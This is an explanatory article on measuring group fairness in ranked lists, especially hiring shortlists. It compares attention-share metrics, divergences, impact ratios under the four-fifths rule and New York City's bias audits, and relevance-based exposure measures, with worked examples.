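The last step is to compare the attention share with the reference. The table shows the results of the common methods for the six applicants, with 50% as the reference, and then for the reverse order, in which the three women come first.

| Comparison | Men first | Women first |
|---|---|---|
| Women's attention share minus 50% | −14.5 points | +14.5 points |
| Women's attention share divided by 50% | 0.71 | 1.29 |
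| Women's mean exposure divided by men's | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 1 minus Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| One-sided penalty, women protected | 0.10 | 0 |

The difference between a group's attention and its reference is the easiest comparison to read, and its sign shows whether the group is above or below the reference. But it doesn't show proportion. A group that gets 1% of the attention against a reference of 3% falls two-thirds short, yet the gap is only 2 points, the same as for a group with 48% against 50%. *Learning Fair Ranking Policies* takes the absolute value, which also removes the direction.

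Ratios show proportion but not the amount of attention involved, and they are unstable when the denominator is small. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* points out that some of them approach infinity as the dominant group disappears from the list. Schumacher and colleagues found a subtler flaw, that the ratio of mean exposures does not average 1 over random orders. With one woman and one man in a list of two, the ratio of her exposure to his is 1.58 if she is first and 0.63 if she is second. The average is 1.11, so deciding the order by coin toss appears to favour women. If the ratio is inverted, it appears to favour men. Taking logarithms of the ratios removes this problem.

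Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For each group, it multiplies the attention share by the logarithm of that share divided by the reference share, then sums the results. It works for any number of groups, but it is infinite if a group with some attention has a reference share of zero, and it can change if the two distributions are swapped. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 1.

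This comparison is called attention-weighted rank fairness, and it works with any distance function. The 2022 Wikipedia contest used 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a perfect score is 1. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) uses the same version to compare systems that re-rank search results with and without step-by-step reasoning. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) applies the measure to suggested connections in a network, where each item is a pair of people and the groups are kinds of pair. The paper uses it as an independent check because the method under study picks each link to keep a Kullback–Leibler divergence low, and the usual score adds up that same divergence down the list.

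Divergences have no sign. In the table, the score is the same whether the men or the women are at the top. Schumacher and colleagues require, among other things, that a metric show which group is worse off, and a score whose best value is also its highest cannot do so. An auditor who publishes a divergence should publish the attention shares next to it.

The size of a divergence is also hard to interpret. Putting all the men first is the worst possible order for the women, yet it scores 0.98 out of 1, or 0.88 in software that returns the square root of the divergence. The leading systems in the Wikipedia contest scored about 0.5, but the contest divided attention among many combinations of region and gender, so the two results are hardly comparable. The contest then multiplied fairness by a relevance score. The winner's fairness score was 0.499, lower than the 0.525 of the three systems behind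 it, but it came first because its relevance score was 0.72 against their 0.60.

*Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking* (2018) uses a one-sided penalty, which squares the gap in mean exposure if the protected group is behind and is zero otherwise. A positive value therefore always means that the protected group is behind. This suits the paper's purpose of training a ranking model not to disadvantage a particular group, but as an audit measure it would miss any disadvantage to the other group.

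Sapiezynski and colleagues originally used a statistical test. They divide the gap by the standard error expected for a sample as long as the list, and in their example audits they call a list unfair if the result is above 1. For the six applicants, the gap is 14.5 points and the standard error is about 20, so the list passes, even though it ranks all three women last, the worst possible order for them. A random shuffle would do this only one time in twenty. In a list of 100 with the same attention shares, the gap would be 2.9 standard errors. The test treats the attention share as if it were a simple count of people, which makes it crude for short lists.

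## How attention share differs from counting who was selected

A group's attention share depends on how many of its members are in a list and how high they rank. US employment law has mostly relied on a simpler measure, the fraction of each group's applicants that an employer selects, and audits of hiring software have adopted it. The two measures often agree, but a list that looks balanced by one can look badly skewed by the other.

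### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the fraction of its candidates who make the list or pass the cut-off. If 100 Hispanic women apply for a job and the employer interviews 40 of them, their selection rate is 40%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the group with the highest rate has an impact ratio of 1.

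The four-fifths rule sets a threshold for this ratio. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies issued in 1978. In the codified version (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of "adverse impact" on a race, sex or ethnic group. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must then show that the procedure is valid, for example that its scores predict performance on the job.

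The 80% line is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger one may not count if it is based on only a few people, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual mix of applicants.

Under one provision of the guidelines, evidence that justifies using a test as a pass/fail screen may not be enough to justify ranking people by the same test, if ranking has the greater adverse impact. But the guidelines use selection rates to detect adverse impact and offer no separate way to measure the effect of ranking. The agencies also don't usually examine the individual steps of a hiring process if its overall result shows no adverse impact.

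The guidelines may soon be rescinded. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to finish rescinding its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, presumably these, went to the White House for review.

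Rescinding the guidelines would not change Title VII. An applicant could still sue over a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others (a disparate impact), and the employer would have to show that the practice was job-related and necessary to the business. It is unclear whether courts would still find the guidelines persuasive.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers in New York City from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and the results are public. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies what auditors must calculate. The rule took effect on 5 July 2023, according to the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023).

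For a tool that selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the fraction of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor does this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The rule requires employers to publish the ratios but does not set a minimum passing ratio.

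In the department's worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.979. The lowest ratio, 0.789, is for Native American women, of whom the tool selects 7 out of 17. Selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. Because these women make up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave out their ratio, but has to explain why and still publish their numbers and selection rate.

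The rule explicitly covers tools that rank people, but the required calculations use only a single cut-off from the ranking. A scoring rate is a selection rate with the cut-off at the median, so the highest-scoring applicant counts the same as one who barely made the top half. Holistic AI, an auditing company, warned in a public comment on the draft rule that the measure could be misleading when the distribution of scores has two peaks. Suppose ten members of group A score 90 and ten score 20, while ten members of group B score 60 and ten score 40. The median is 50, half of each group is above it, and the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews the ten highest scorers, all of them will be from group A.

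The rule also excludes some uses of ranked lists. It defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so its rates leave out people whom recruiters find by searching profiles. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a recruiter reads a ranked list from the top but gives the ranking no formal weight, the tool could easily fall outside the rule, even though the order determines whom the recruiter sees.

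Researchers use the same method outside legal audits. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared hiring software made by their employer, Eightfold, with nine general-purpose language models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. They split the scores at the median and compared the groups' pass rates. For race, the lowest impact ratio was 0.957 for Eightfold's software and ranged from 0.640 to 0.809 for the language models. For combinations of race and gender, the lowest ratio was 0.906 for Eightfold's software and below 0.8 for every language model.

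This is a vendor's test of its own product, and the cut-off was more lenient than it sounds. Anzenberg and colleagues counted their product's scores at or above the median as passes, and roughly 60% to 70% of each group passed. A lenient cut-off makes a low impact ratio less likely. With the scores from GPT-4o, one of the language models, 59.3% of Native American candidates and 76.6% of Asian candidates passed, a ratio of 0.774. Native American candidates therefore failed 1.7 times as often as Asian candidates (41% against 23%). Whatever the cut-off, the ratios don't show who was near the top.

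### Three lists from one pool

Suppose an employer has 40 applicants, 20 from group A and 20 from group B, and software picks ten and ranks them. The table compares three possible lists, using the logarithmic weights and the geometric weights with a stopping probability of 0.3.

| | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, first place to tenth | A A A A A B B B B B | A B A B A B A B A B | B B B A A A A A A A |
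| Selection rate of A | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| Selection rate of B | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| Impact ratio for B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| B's attention share, logarithmic | 35% | 45% | 47% |
| B's attention share, geometric | 14% | 41% | 68% |

Lists 1 and 2 each match the order of one of Yang and Stoyanovich's lists of men and women. An auditor who only counts who was selected cannot tell Lists 1 and 2 apart, because both have a perfect impact ratio. But B's attention share is much lower in List 1 than in List 2, especially under geometric weights.

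List 3 fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin. Yet B gets 47% of the attention under logarithmic weights, more than in either of the lists that pass, and over two-thirds under geometric weights. List 3 is the worst of the three for B if the employer interviews all ten people, but the best for B if the employer interviews only the first three, in which case nobody from A gets an interview.

The four-fifths rule is also very coarse for a list this short. With equal numbers of A and B in the pool, four B candidates and six A candidates give an impact ratio of 0.67, so only an even split passes. Picking ten of the 40 applicants at random would give a split at least as uneven as seven to three 27% of the time. List 3 is therefore weak evidence of bias in selection, and the guidelines' exception for small numbers would probably apply. List 1 is much stronger evidence of a problem with the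 order. Ordering its ten people at random would put one group in all of the top five places only 2 times in 252.

### Splitting a disparity into selection and order

An auditor can separate these two effects. The selection gap is a group's top-k share minus its share of the candidate pool, and the ordering gap is its attention share minus its top-k share. When *k* is the length of the list, the top-k share cancels out, so the two gaps add up to the group's attention share minus its pool share. The table gives the gaps for B in percentage points.

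| List | Weights | Selection gap | Ordering gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logarithmic | 0 | −14.9 | −14.9 |
| 1 | Geometric | 0 | −35.6 | −35.6 |
| 2 | Logarithmic | 0 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| 2 | Geometric | 0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
| 3 | Logarithmic | −20.0 | +16.9 | −3.1 |
| 3 | Geometric | −20.0 | +37.6 | +17.6 |

The selection gap is a count, so it does not depend on the weights the auditor chooses. Uncertainty about how people read lists affects only the ordering gap.

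List 3 shows that an attention share reported alone can also hide a problem. Under logarithmic weights, the list's total gap is only 3 points, the smallest in the table, because B's high places nearly make up for its missing members. But the positions of the three B candidates at the top do nothing for the 17 who didn't make the list.

The split between the selection gap and the ordering gap depends on where the list ends, even when the people and their scores stay the same. If the employer never looks past fifth place, List 1 has a selection gap of −50 points and no ordering gap, because no B candidate is left in the list. The two gaps therefore don't always come from separate retrieval and ranking stages. If a system scores all 40 applicants and shows the best ten, one set of scores produces both gaps.

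### An attention share is an average of counts

A group's attention share is a weighted average of its top-k shares at every possible cut-off, so measuring attention is more closely related to counting who was selected than it appears from the three lists. We can therefore tell when the choice of weights can change the result.

Let *w*ₖ be the weight of place *k* and *S*ₖ the group's share of the first *k* places. The group then has *kS*ₖ members in those places, so *kS*ₖ − (*k* − 1)*S*ₖ₋₁ is 1 if the person in place *k* belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. Multiplying this difference by *w*ₖ and summing over the list gives the group's total weight.

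In that sum, each *kS*ₖ appears twice. It appears once multiplied by *w*ₖ, and once with a minus sign multiplied by *w*ₖ₊₁, the weight of the next place. Collecting the two terms gives *kS*ₖ(*w*ₖ − *w*ₖ₊₁). The last place has no next place, so the weight after it is zero. Dividing by *W* gives the identity:

attention share = sum over all *k* of *c*ₖ × *S*ₖ, where *c*ₖ = *k*(*w*ₖ − *w*ₖ₊₁) / *W*

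The coefficients *c*ₖ add up to 1, since a group that filled the whole list would have a top-k share of 1 at every cut-off and an attention share of 1. If the weights never increase down the list, none of the coefficients is negative.

Suppose each reader looks with equal care at every result down to some place and then stops, and different readers may stop at different places. The coefficient *c*ₖ is then the fraction of all looks that come from readers who stop at place *k*. Any set of weights that never increases down the ranking is equivalent to some mixture of such readers.

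| Cut-off *k* | B's top-k share, List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | Coefficient, logarithmic | Coefficient, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8.1% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 5.8% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 100% | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 3.9% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| 6 | 17% | 50% | 50% | 3.0% | 9.3% |
| 7 | 29% | 43% | 43% | 2.8% | 7.6% |
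| 8 | 38% | 50% | 38% | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| 9 | 44% | 44% | 33% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 63.6% | 12.5% |

Multiplying each share in the List 3 column by its logarithmic coefficient and adding the results gives B's attention share, 46.9%. In a list of ten, logarithmic weights produce milder results than geometric ones because nearly two-thirds of a logarithmic attention share is the group's share of the ten places (last row), and order affects only the remaining third. With geometric weights, the group's share of the ten places contributes only an eighth.

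### When the choice of weights can't change the verdict

Attention share is a weighted average of a group's top-k shares when the weights decrease at every place. If the group's top-k share is below its reference share at one or more cut-offs and never above it, its attention share must also be below the reference. This holds for logarithmic, geometric or any other decreasing weights, so we can conclude that the group is under-exposed without knowing exactly how people read the list. Group B in Lists 1 and 2 is an example.

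In List 3, by contrast, B's top-k share crosses the reference. It starts at 100%, falls to exactly 50% at the sixth place and ends at 30%. Whether B comes out ahead therefore depends on how much the weights favour the early cut-offs. B is 3 points below its reference with logarithmic weights and almost 18 points above it with geometric weights. With geometric weights, B is ahead when the stopping probability is above about 0.165 and behind when it is lower. A stopping probability of 0.165 corresponds to readers who look at six results on average in a long list.

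If a group's top-k share is above its reference at some cut-offs and below it at others, the direction of the overall disparity depends on how the places are weighted. A group that is above its reference at even one cut-off will be above it overall under some set of decreasing weights, such as one that gives nearly equal weight to the places up to that cut-off and almost none to the rest. So an auditor can start by plotting the top-k share at every cut-off. If the curve stays on one side of the reference, the direction of the disparity is clear, and only its size depends on the model of the reader.

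The most serious limit of this check is that it can find very small disparities. List 2 alternates as evenly as a list with A in first place can, yet B is still under-exposed under any decreasing weights. Swapping the groups would make A under-exposed instead. In a single list, the group in first place has a top-k share of 100% at the first cut-off, so only the other group can be behind at every cut-off. The argument also requires weights that decrease down the list. It fails if the second result gets more attention than the first, as some recent figures for desktop searches on Google suggest, because the first coefficient is then negative.

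### Measures between counting and weighing

Several well-known measures fall between an impact ratio and an attention share. Most compare top-k shares with a reference at one or more cut-offs, but differ in which cut-offs they use and how they combine the results. The table gives their values for the three lists, with B as the protected group. The reference is 50% except for the prefix difference, which uses B's share of the list.

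| Measure | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | Sensitive to order within the ten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew@10 for B | 0 | 0 | −0.51 | No |
| MinSkew@10 | 0 | 0 | −0.51 | No |
| Skew@5 for B | −∞ | −0.22 | +0.18 | Only to moves across fifth place |
| Normalised discounted KL divergence | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Prefix difference (every cut-off) | 1 | 0.39 | 1 | Yes |
| Average FA*IR probability | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.67 | Yes |
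| Pairwise parity | −1 | −0.2 | +1 | Yes |

Geyik and colleagues, who worked on LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, defined Skew@k as the natural logarithm of a group's top-k share divided by its reference share. The skew is zero when the two shares are equal and negative when the group is underrepresented. In their example, where men are 40% of the pool and 20% of the first 100 results, the men's Skew@100 is ln(0.2 / 0.4), or −0.69. MinSkew@k is the lowest skew of any group, and MaxSkew@k is the highest. LinkedIn used MinSkew to evaluate its rankings.

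Skew is a selection measure. If the reference is a group's share of the pool, the ratio inside the logarithm equals the group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the whole pool. The exponential of MinSkew minus MaxSkew is therefore the lowest impact ratio of any group. For List 3 this is exp(−0.51 − 0.34), or 0.43. Like the impact ratio, skew doesn't change when people within the first *k* places swap positions. It becomes minus infinity when a group has nobody above the cut-off, as happens to B in List 1 when the cut-off is the fifth place.

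Geyik and colleagues also proposed a measure that does account for order, called normalised discounted KL divergence. It calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups' shares and their reference shares for the first place, the first two places, the first three and so on. It then averages the results using logarithmic weights, so that imbalances near the top count more. A perfect score would be 0, but no single list can reach it if two groups have equal reference shares, because only one group can hold first place. In List 2, the first place accounts for 0.15 of the total of 0.16.

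Yang and Stoyanovich's prefix measures have the same structure. They add up weighted differences between shares and divide the total by the highest value that any ordering of the same people could give. Variants use a ratio or a Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the difference. The original measures check only every tenth place, so in a list of ten the only check covers the whole list and is useless. The table therefore checks every place.

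Lists 1 and 3 both have a prefix difference of 1, the worst possible score, although B is at the bottom of one and at the top of the other. Schumacher and colleagues point out that these measures cannot show whether the protected group is over- or underrepresented. The measure uses the list's own composition as its reference, so it also doesn't account for who was left out. List 3's bad score comes entirely from B being first, not from its low impact ratio.

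The ratio variant divides the protected group's share of the first *k* places by the other group's share, and sets the result to zero when the other group is absent, to avoid dividing by zero. The first three places of List 3 are all B, so the measure treats them as if they contained no B candidates. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* also notes that the normalising constant is hard to compute when some people have no group label.

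The FA*IR test also checks every cut-off, but only for shortages. With a reference of 50%, it compares B's places with a series of fair coin tosses. In List 1, B has none of the first five places. The probability of this is about 3%, low enough to fail at the 5% level even after an adjustment for testing ten cut-offs. List 2 passes. List 3 also passes, although it violates the four-fifths rule, because three B candidates out of ten could easily happen by chance.

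*Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* turns this test into a score by averaging the probabilities over all the cut-offs, where a higher score means a fairer list. List 3 scores 0.67 and the alternating list scores 0.59, so putting the protected group first improves the score. This is because the test was designed to protect one group from being underrepresented, but it makes the average a poor measure of balance. The test also requires exactly two groups and a definite label for everyone.

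Pairwise parity doesn't use cut-offs. It compares every A candidate with every B candidate, subtracts the number of pairs in which A is higher from the number in which B is higher, and divides by the total number of pairs. In List 2, B is higher in 10 of the 25 pairs and A in 15, which gives −0.2. The score ranges from −1 if B is always lower to +1 if B is always higher, so unlike a divergence, it shows which group tends to rank higher.

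However, swapping the people in first and second place changes pairwise parity by the same amount as swapping those in ninth and tenth. Pairwise parity has the same sign as an ordering gap calculated with weights of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. These weights decline much more gently at the top than most evidence on reading suggests. Schumacher and colleagues also restrict pairwise parity to systems that rank the whole pool. In a shorter list, it leaves out all pairs in which one or both people are missing, which is why List 3 gets a perfect +1 for B. Related pairwise measures track how often the more relevant person in a pair ranks higher, so they need relevance estimates.

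None of these measures is best for every purpose. Schumacher and colleagues checked eleven group fairness metrics, including the prefix measures, pairwise parity and several based on exposure, against thirteen properties that a good metric might have. Most metrics satisfied only a few, and they did particularly badly when the system ranked the whole pool. An auditor who wants to detect a bad order mainly needs a measure that is sensitive to position and whose sign shows which group is behind. The ordering gap has both properties but requires a model of the reader. The top-k shares at every cut-off also have both and require no model, but they form a curve instead of a single number.

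### The case for selection parity

Selection parity means that groups have equal selection rates, regardless of how the selected people are ranked. It has advantages for hiring because an employer, an auditor and a judge can all calculate a selection rate from the same records and get the same result without guessing how a recruiter reads. Federal agencies have used the four-fifths rule since 1978, and the New York City law explicitly requires impact ratios. Nobody has comparable legal experience with an attention share of 35%, and an employer's lawyers could reasonably challenge any weights an auditor picked.

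In some processes, only selection matters. If an employer gives the same online test to the first 50 applicants in a ranking and then ignores their order, an attention share could show a disparity that harms nobody. Selection rates also measure the outcome applicants care about most directly, a job or an interview, while attention is only a step towards it.

Counting at a later stage can also reveal a bad order. If the employer works down List 1 and hires the first three people, all three are from A, so B's impact ratio is 0 for hiring even though it was 1 for the shortlist. This may be the best defence of selection rates, because if order matters, it should eventually affect who gets hired, and a count of the hires will show it.

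### Why a count alone isn't enough

Hires alone are weak evidence because there are so few of them. If three people were picked at random from the 40 applicants, all three would come from the same group 23% of the time. An auditor would need data from many vacancies to be confident, while the order of the single ten-person shortlist in List 1 already gives stronger evidence. The company that sells the ranking tool also may not know whom its customers hired, and some people in ranked lists, such as those in image search results, never face a yes-or-no decision.

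A system could also satisfy selection parity by ranking people as before and then adding members of an underrepresented group at the bottom until the selection rates were equal, as in List 1. If recruiters rarely reach the bottom half, this would improve the employer's impact ratio but do little for the added candidates. Conversely, a system judged only by attention share could put a few members of a group at the top and leave out the rest, as in List 3.

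Counting who was selected also relies on an assumption about readers. A top-k share gives equal weight to the first k positions and none to the rest, so anyone who reports the impact ratio of a shortlist has adopted that reader model.

In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup compared selection counts with measures based on ranking order. They used language models to write 100 résumés, then made versions that differed only in a signal of a personal characteristic, such as gender, age or disability. They ranked all the résumés against five job descriptions and tested whether the change moved people across the shortlist's cut-off or elsewhere in the ranking.

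For every version, the fraction of people who stayed above the cut-off and the changes in scores were within tolerance. Two measures that depend on order, the average change in rank and a standard score for ranking quality, gave borderline results. One of these was for the neutral version, which had no added signal, so the order-based measures picked up some instability unrelated to the groups. A borderline result needs to be compared with that background level before it is treated as bias.

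## When exposure should follow relevance

Equal exposure ignores how well candidates fit the job. If most members of one group are qualified and most members of another aren't, giving both groups the same average exposure pushes qualified people down the list. That is bad for the employer and arguably unfair to those people. The usual answer is to make exposure proportional to relevance. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) still describes an equal ratio of exposure to relevance as the common aim of exposure-based fairness metrics.

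### What equal exposure costs

Singh and Joachims used discounted cumulative gain to measure how much equal exposure reduces ranking quality for their six job applicants. Sorting by relevance gives a score of 3.819. The best ranking that gives men and women equal average exposure scores 3.803, which is 0.4% lower. That ranking switches at random between two orders. Its score implies that in both orders a man and a woman take the first two places, another such pair takes the next two, and the last pair takes the bottom two. The loss is small because the applicants are almost equally relevant.

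They then changed the women's relevance to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, while the men kept values of about 0.8. The rule ignores relevance, so it produces the same ranking as before, and roughly every second applicant is now unsuitable. The paper doesn't print the new scores, but by its formula the score falls from about 2.53 to 1.99, or 21%. If all the relevant items are in one group and the other group is enormous, the value of an equal-exposure ranking approaches zero.

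Real cases fall somewhere between these two. *Towards FairRAG* reports that forcing equal exposure tends to promote less relevant documents.

### Two ratios that take account of relevance

The disparate treatment ratio divides each group's mean exposure by its average relevance, then divides one group's result by the other's. It equals 1 when exposure is proportional to relevance. For the six applicants, with the men's figures first, it is (0.71 / 0.80) / (0.39 / 0.77), or about 1.75. (The paper prints slightly different relevance values in different places, but all of them give about 1.75.)

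The men in this list are 4% more relevant than the women but get 82% more exposure, so the difference in relevance justifies very little of the difference in exposure. If exposure were proportional to relevance, the women would get 49% of it instead of 35.5%.

The disparate impact ratio replaces exposure with expected clicks. Singh and Joachims assume that a reader clicks on an item if they look at it and find it relevant, so an item's expected click rate is its exposure times its relevance. The ratio divides each group's average click rate by its average relevance and compares the results.

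The two ratios have similar formulas but can contradict each other. A group's click rate divided by its relevance is the average exposure of its members, weighted by their relevance. A disparate impact ratio of 1 therefore requires the groups to have equal weighted exposure, however much they differ in relevance. The table shows the ratios when all the men are ranked above all the women. Values above 1 mean the women are behind.

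| Men's result divided by women's | Women's average relevance 0.77 | Women's average relevance 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Disparate treatment ratio | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 1.82 | 1.76 |

In the last column, the disparate treatment ratio shows the men as badly under-exposed, although they hold the top three places. Proportional exposure would give the women one-fortieth of the men's exposure. No order of the six people can do that under logarithmic weights, because even the bottom three places get 55% as much exposure as the top three. Singh and Joachims point out that adding items from neither group can make proportional exposure achievable.

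When exposure should be proportional to relevance, the fair amount also depends on the relevance scale. If relevance is a grade from 0 to 4, an item with grade 4 should get 1.33 times as much exposure as one with grade 3. Search researchers often convert a grade to 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, which turns these grades into 15 and 7 and raises the ratio to 2.14. Singh and Joachims call the choice of conversion somewhat arbitrary. The choice changes how much exposure counts as fair, even though it doesn't change the order of a list sorted by relevance.

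The names of the ratios are also misleading. In US law, disparate treatment generally means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and a ranking could have a high disparate treatment ratio without any such intent. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* renames the measures the exposed utility ratio and the realized utility ratio, arguing that the wider literature on fair algorithms uses the original terms differently and that the exposure a system gives people is an impact, not a treatment.

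Both ratios can be infinite or undefined if one group has no relevant items, which is common when a search has few good results. They also require exactly two groups and a definite group label for everyone. For these reasons, *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* recommends expected exposure loss instead.

### The exposure an ideal system would give

*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) starts from the principle that items equally relevant to a query should get equal exposure on average. A single fixed list always breaks this rule, because one of two equally relevant items has to come first. The paper therefore compares rankings with an ideal system that puts all the relevant items above all the irrelevant ones and shuffles the items within each set for each search. Each relevant item's target exposure is the average weight of the positions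 that the relevant items share.

Suppose A and B are qualified for a job, C and D are not, and each place in the ranking gets half the weight of the one above (1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125). The target exposure is 0.75 each for A and B and about 0.19 each for C and D. Expected exposure loss is the sum of the squared differences between each person's actual and target exposure.

| System | A | B | C | D | Disparity | Relevance | Loss |
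|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.20 | 2.39 | 0 |
| Always A, B, C, D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.33 | 2.39 | 0.13 |
| Shuffles all four | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.32 |
| Always C, D, A, B | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.40 |

Expanding the squares shows that the loss equals disparity minus relevance plus a constant, here 1.20. Disparity is the sum of the squared exposures and is high when a few people get most of the attention. Relevance is twice the sum of each person's exposure times their target, and is high when the attention goes to qualified people. The best and worst fixed orders have the same disparity because disparity doesn't depend on who is qualified. Shuffling everyone gives the lowest disparity but wastes half the attention on C and D.

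To compare groups, Diaz and colleagues add up the exposure of each group's members and compare the totals with a group target. These totals don't show which members received the exposure. If A and C are women and B and D are men, shuffling all four people gives each group its target, so the group loss is zero even though the system ignores qualifications. The orders A, B, C, D and C, D, A, B also give identical group totals. Diaz and colleagues offer a version that weights each member's exposure by relevance, which resembles the disparate impact ratio and avoids this problem.

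The target also depends on how fine the relevance grades are. If all six of Singh and Joachims' applicants get the same grade, such as "suitable", each should get the same exposure, and the men-first list is unfair. If relevance is recorded to two decimal places, every applicant has a different grade. The only ideal order then puts the men first, so the list that prompted the complaint gets a perfect score of zero. Diaz and colleagues warn that where members of an underrepresented group tend to have lower grades, the target itself will under-expose them, and a different target may be appropriate.

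Spreading exposure among equally good items can have little effect on performance. Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, tested this on twelve systems that retrieve documents for a language model. They counted a document as useful if adding it to the model's prompt improved the model's score on the task. Almost random retrieval reduced performance, but milder randomisation usually had no significant effect, and on some tasks it helped. The study covers individual documents, not demographic groups. It also judged usefulness by measured results rather than opinion, which employers can rarely do for job applicants.

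The relevance of a ranking doesn't determine how it divides exposure. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* tested six re-ranking models on data from the 2022 Wikipedia contest. The relevance score for the first ten places ranged from 0.25 to a perfect 1.00, while the fairness score stayed between 0.33 and 0.35. Most queries had more than ten relevant articles, so a system could fill those places with relevant results in many ways, and nothing in its training favoured a balanced selection.

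### Whether anyone knows the relevance

Every calculation so far has treated relevance as known. Singh and Joachims state this assumption and say that a real system would have to use estimates.

Biased ratings can make an unfair list look fair. Suppose the six applicants are equally suitable, but prejudiced raters give the women an average relevance of 0.44 instead of 0.80. The men-first list then has a disparate treatment ratio of almost exactly 1, although the women still get 45% less exposure. If the raters scored the women even lower, the women would appear to be getting too much exposure. A measure that ignores relevance would still show the 45% gap.

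Clicks have a related problem, since they also reflect past positions. Companies can correct for this by dividing an item's clicks by the estimated probability that readers looked at it. But this corrects only for position, so if employers click less often on women's profiles than on those of equally qualified men, the corrected clicks will still understate the women's relevance.

Some measures need no outside relevance labels. Biega and colleagues' metric, for example, compares exposure with the system's own relevance estimates. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* recommends it when human judgements are sparse, since the usual alternative is to treat every unlabelled item as irrelevant. But the metric then tests only whether exposure matches the system's own scores, so it would not detect the bias in a model that underrates women and gives them correspondingly little exposure.

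Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, ask whether relevance is the right standard for allocating exposure. Search engineers developed the concept to rank results by their usefulness to the searcher, not to determine what the people being ranked deserve. These can differ in hiring, for example, where an employer may value a candidate who will stay for years, while a job seeker gains most from being seen by employers likely to hire them. Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that researchers adopted relevance as a measure of worthiness largely for convenience.

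They proposed five criteria that relevance scores should meet before anyone uses them to allocate exposure, and tested scores learned from simulated clicks. They used three datasets of 50,000 items each, two artificial and one of Wikipedia articles. The simulated users were more likely to click on relevant items and on items near the top, and the model corrected for position.

| Criterion | What it requires | Result on all three datasets |
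|---|---|---|
| Credibility | More worthy items get higher scores | Met |
| Consistency | Scores settle as training continues | Met |
| Stability | Repeated training runs give similar scores | Met |
| Comparability | Ratios between scores match ratios between true worth | Not met for individuals, met for group averages |
| Availability | Every item has an unbiased score | Not met |

The comparability failure matters most, because proportional exposure depends on ratios. The correlation between learned and true relevance was only 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27 on the three datasets, below the threshold of 0.3 that Balagopalan and colleagues had set. However, errors for individuals largely cancelled out within groups. For the Wikipedia articles, the ratio of the two groups' average relevance was 1.04 with the true labels and 1.02 with the learned scores. The availability result is weaker evidence, because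 the test compared the distribution of continuous scores with that of labels that had only a few grades, which made a mismatch almost inevitable.

Using learned relevance instead of true relevance changed the fairness scores only slightly. The exposure ratios went from 0.942 to 0.953, from 3.420 to 3.407, and from 2.180 to 2.210. These differences were statistically significant only when the researchers paired results from the same training run. When they made one group much larger than the other, the difference grew to about 0.1 in one of the artificial datasets, and some systems looked fairer than they were.

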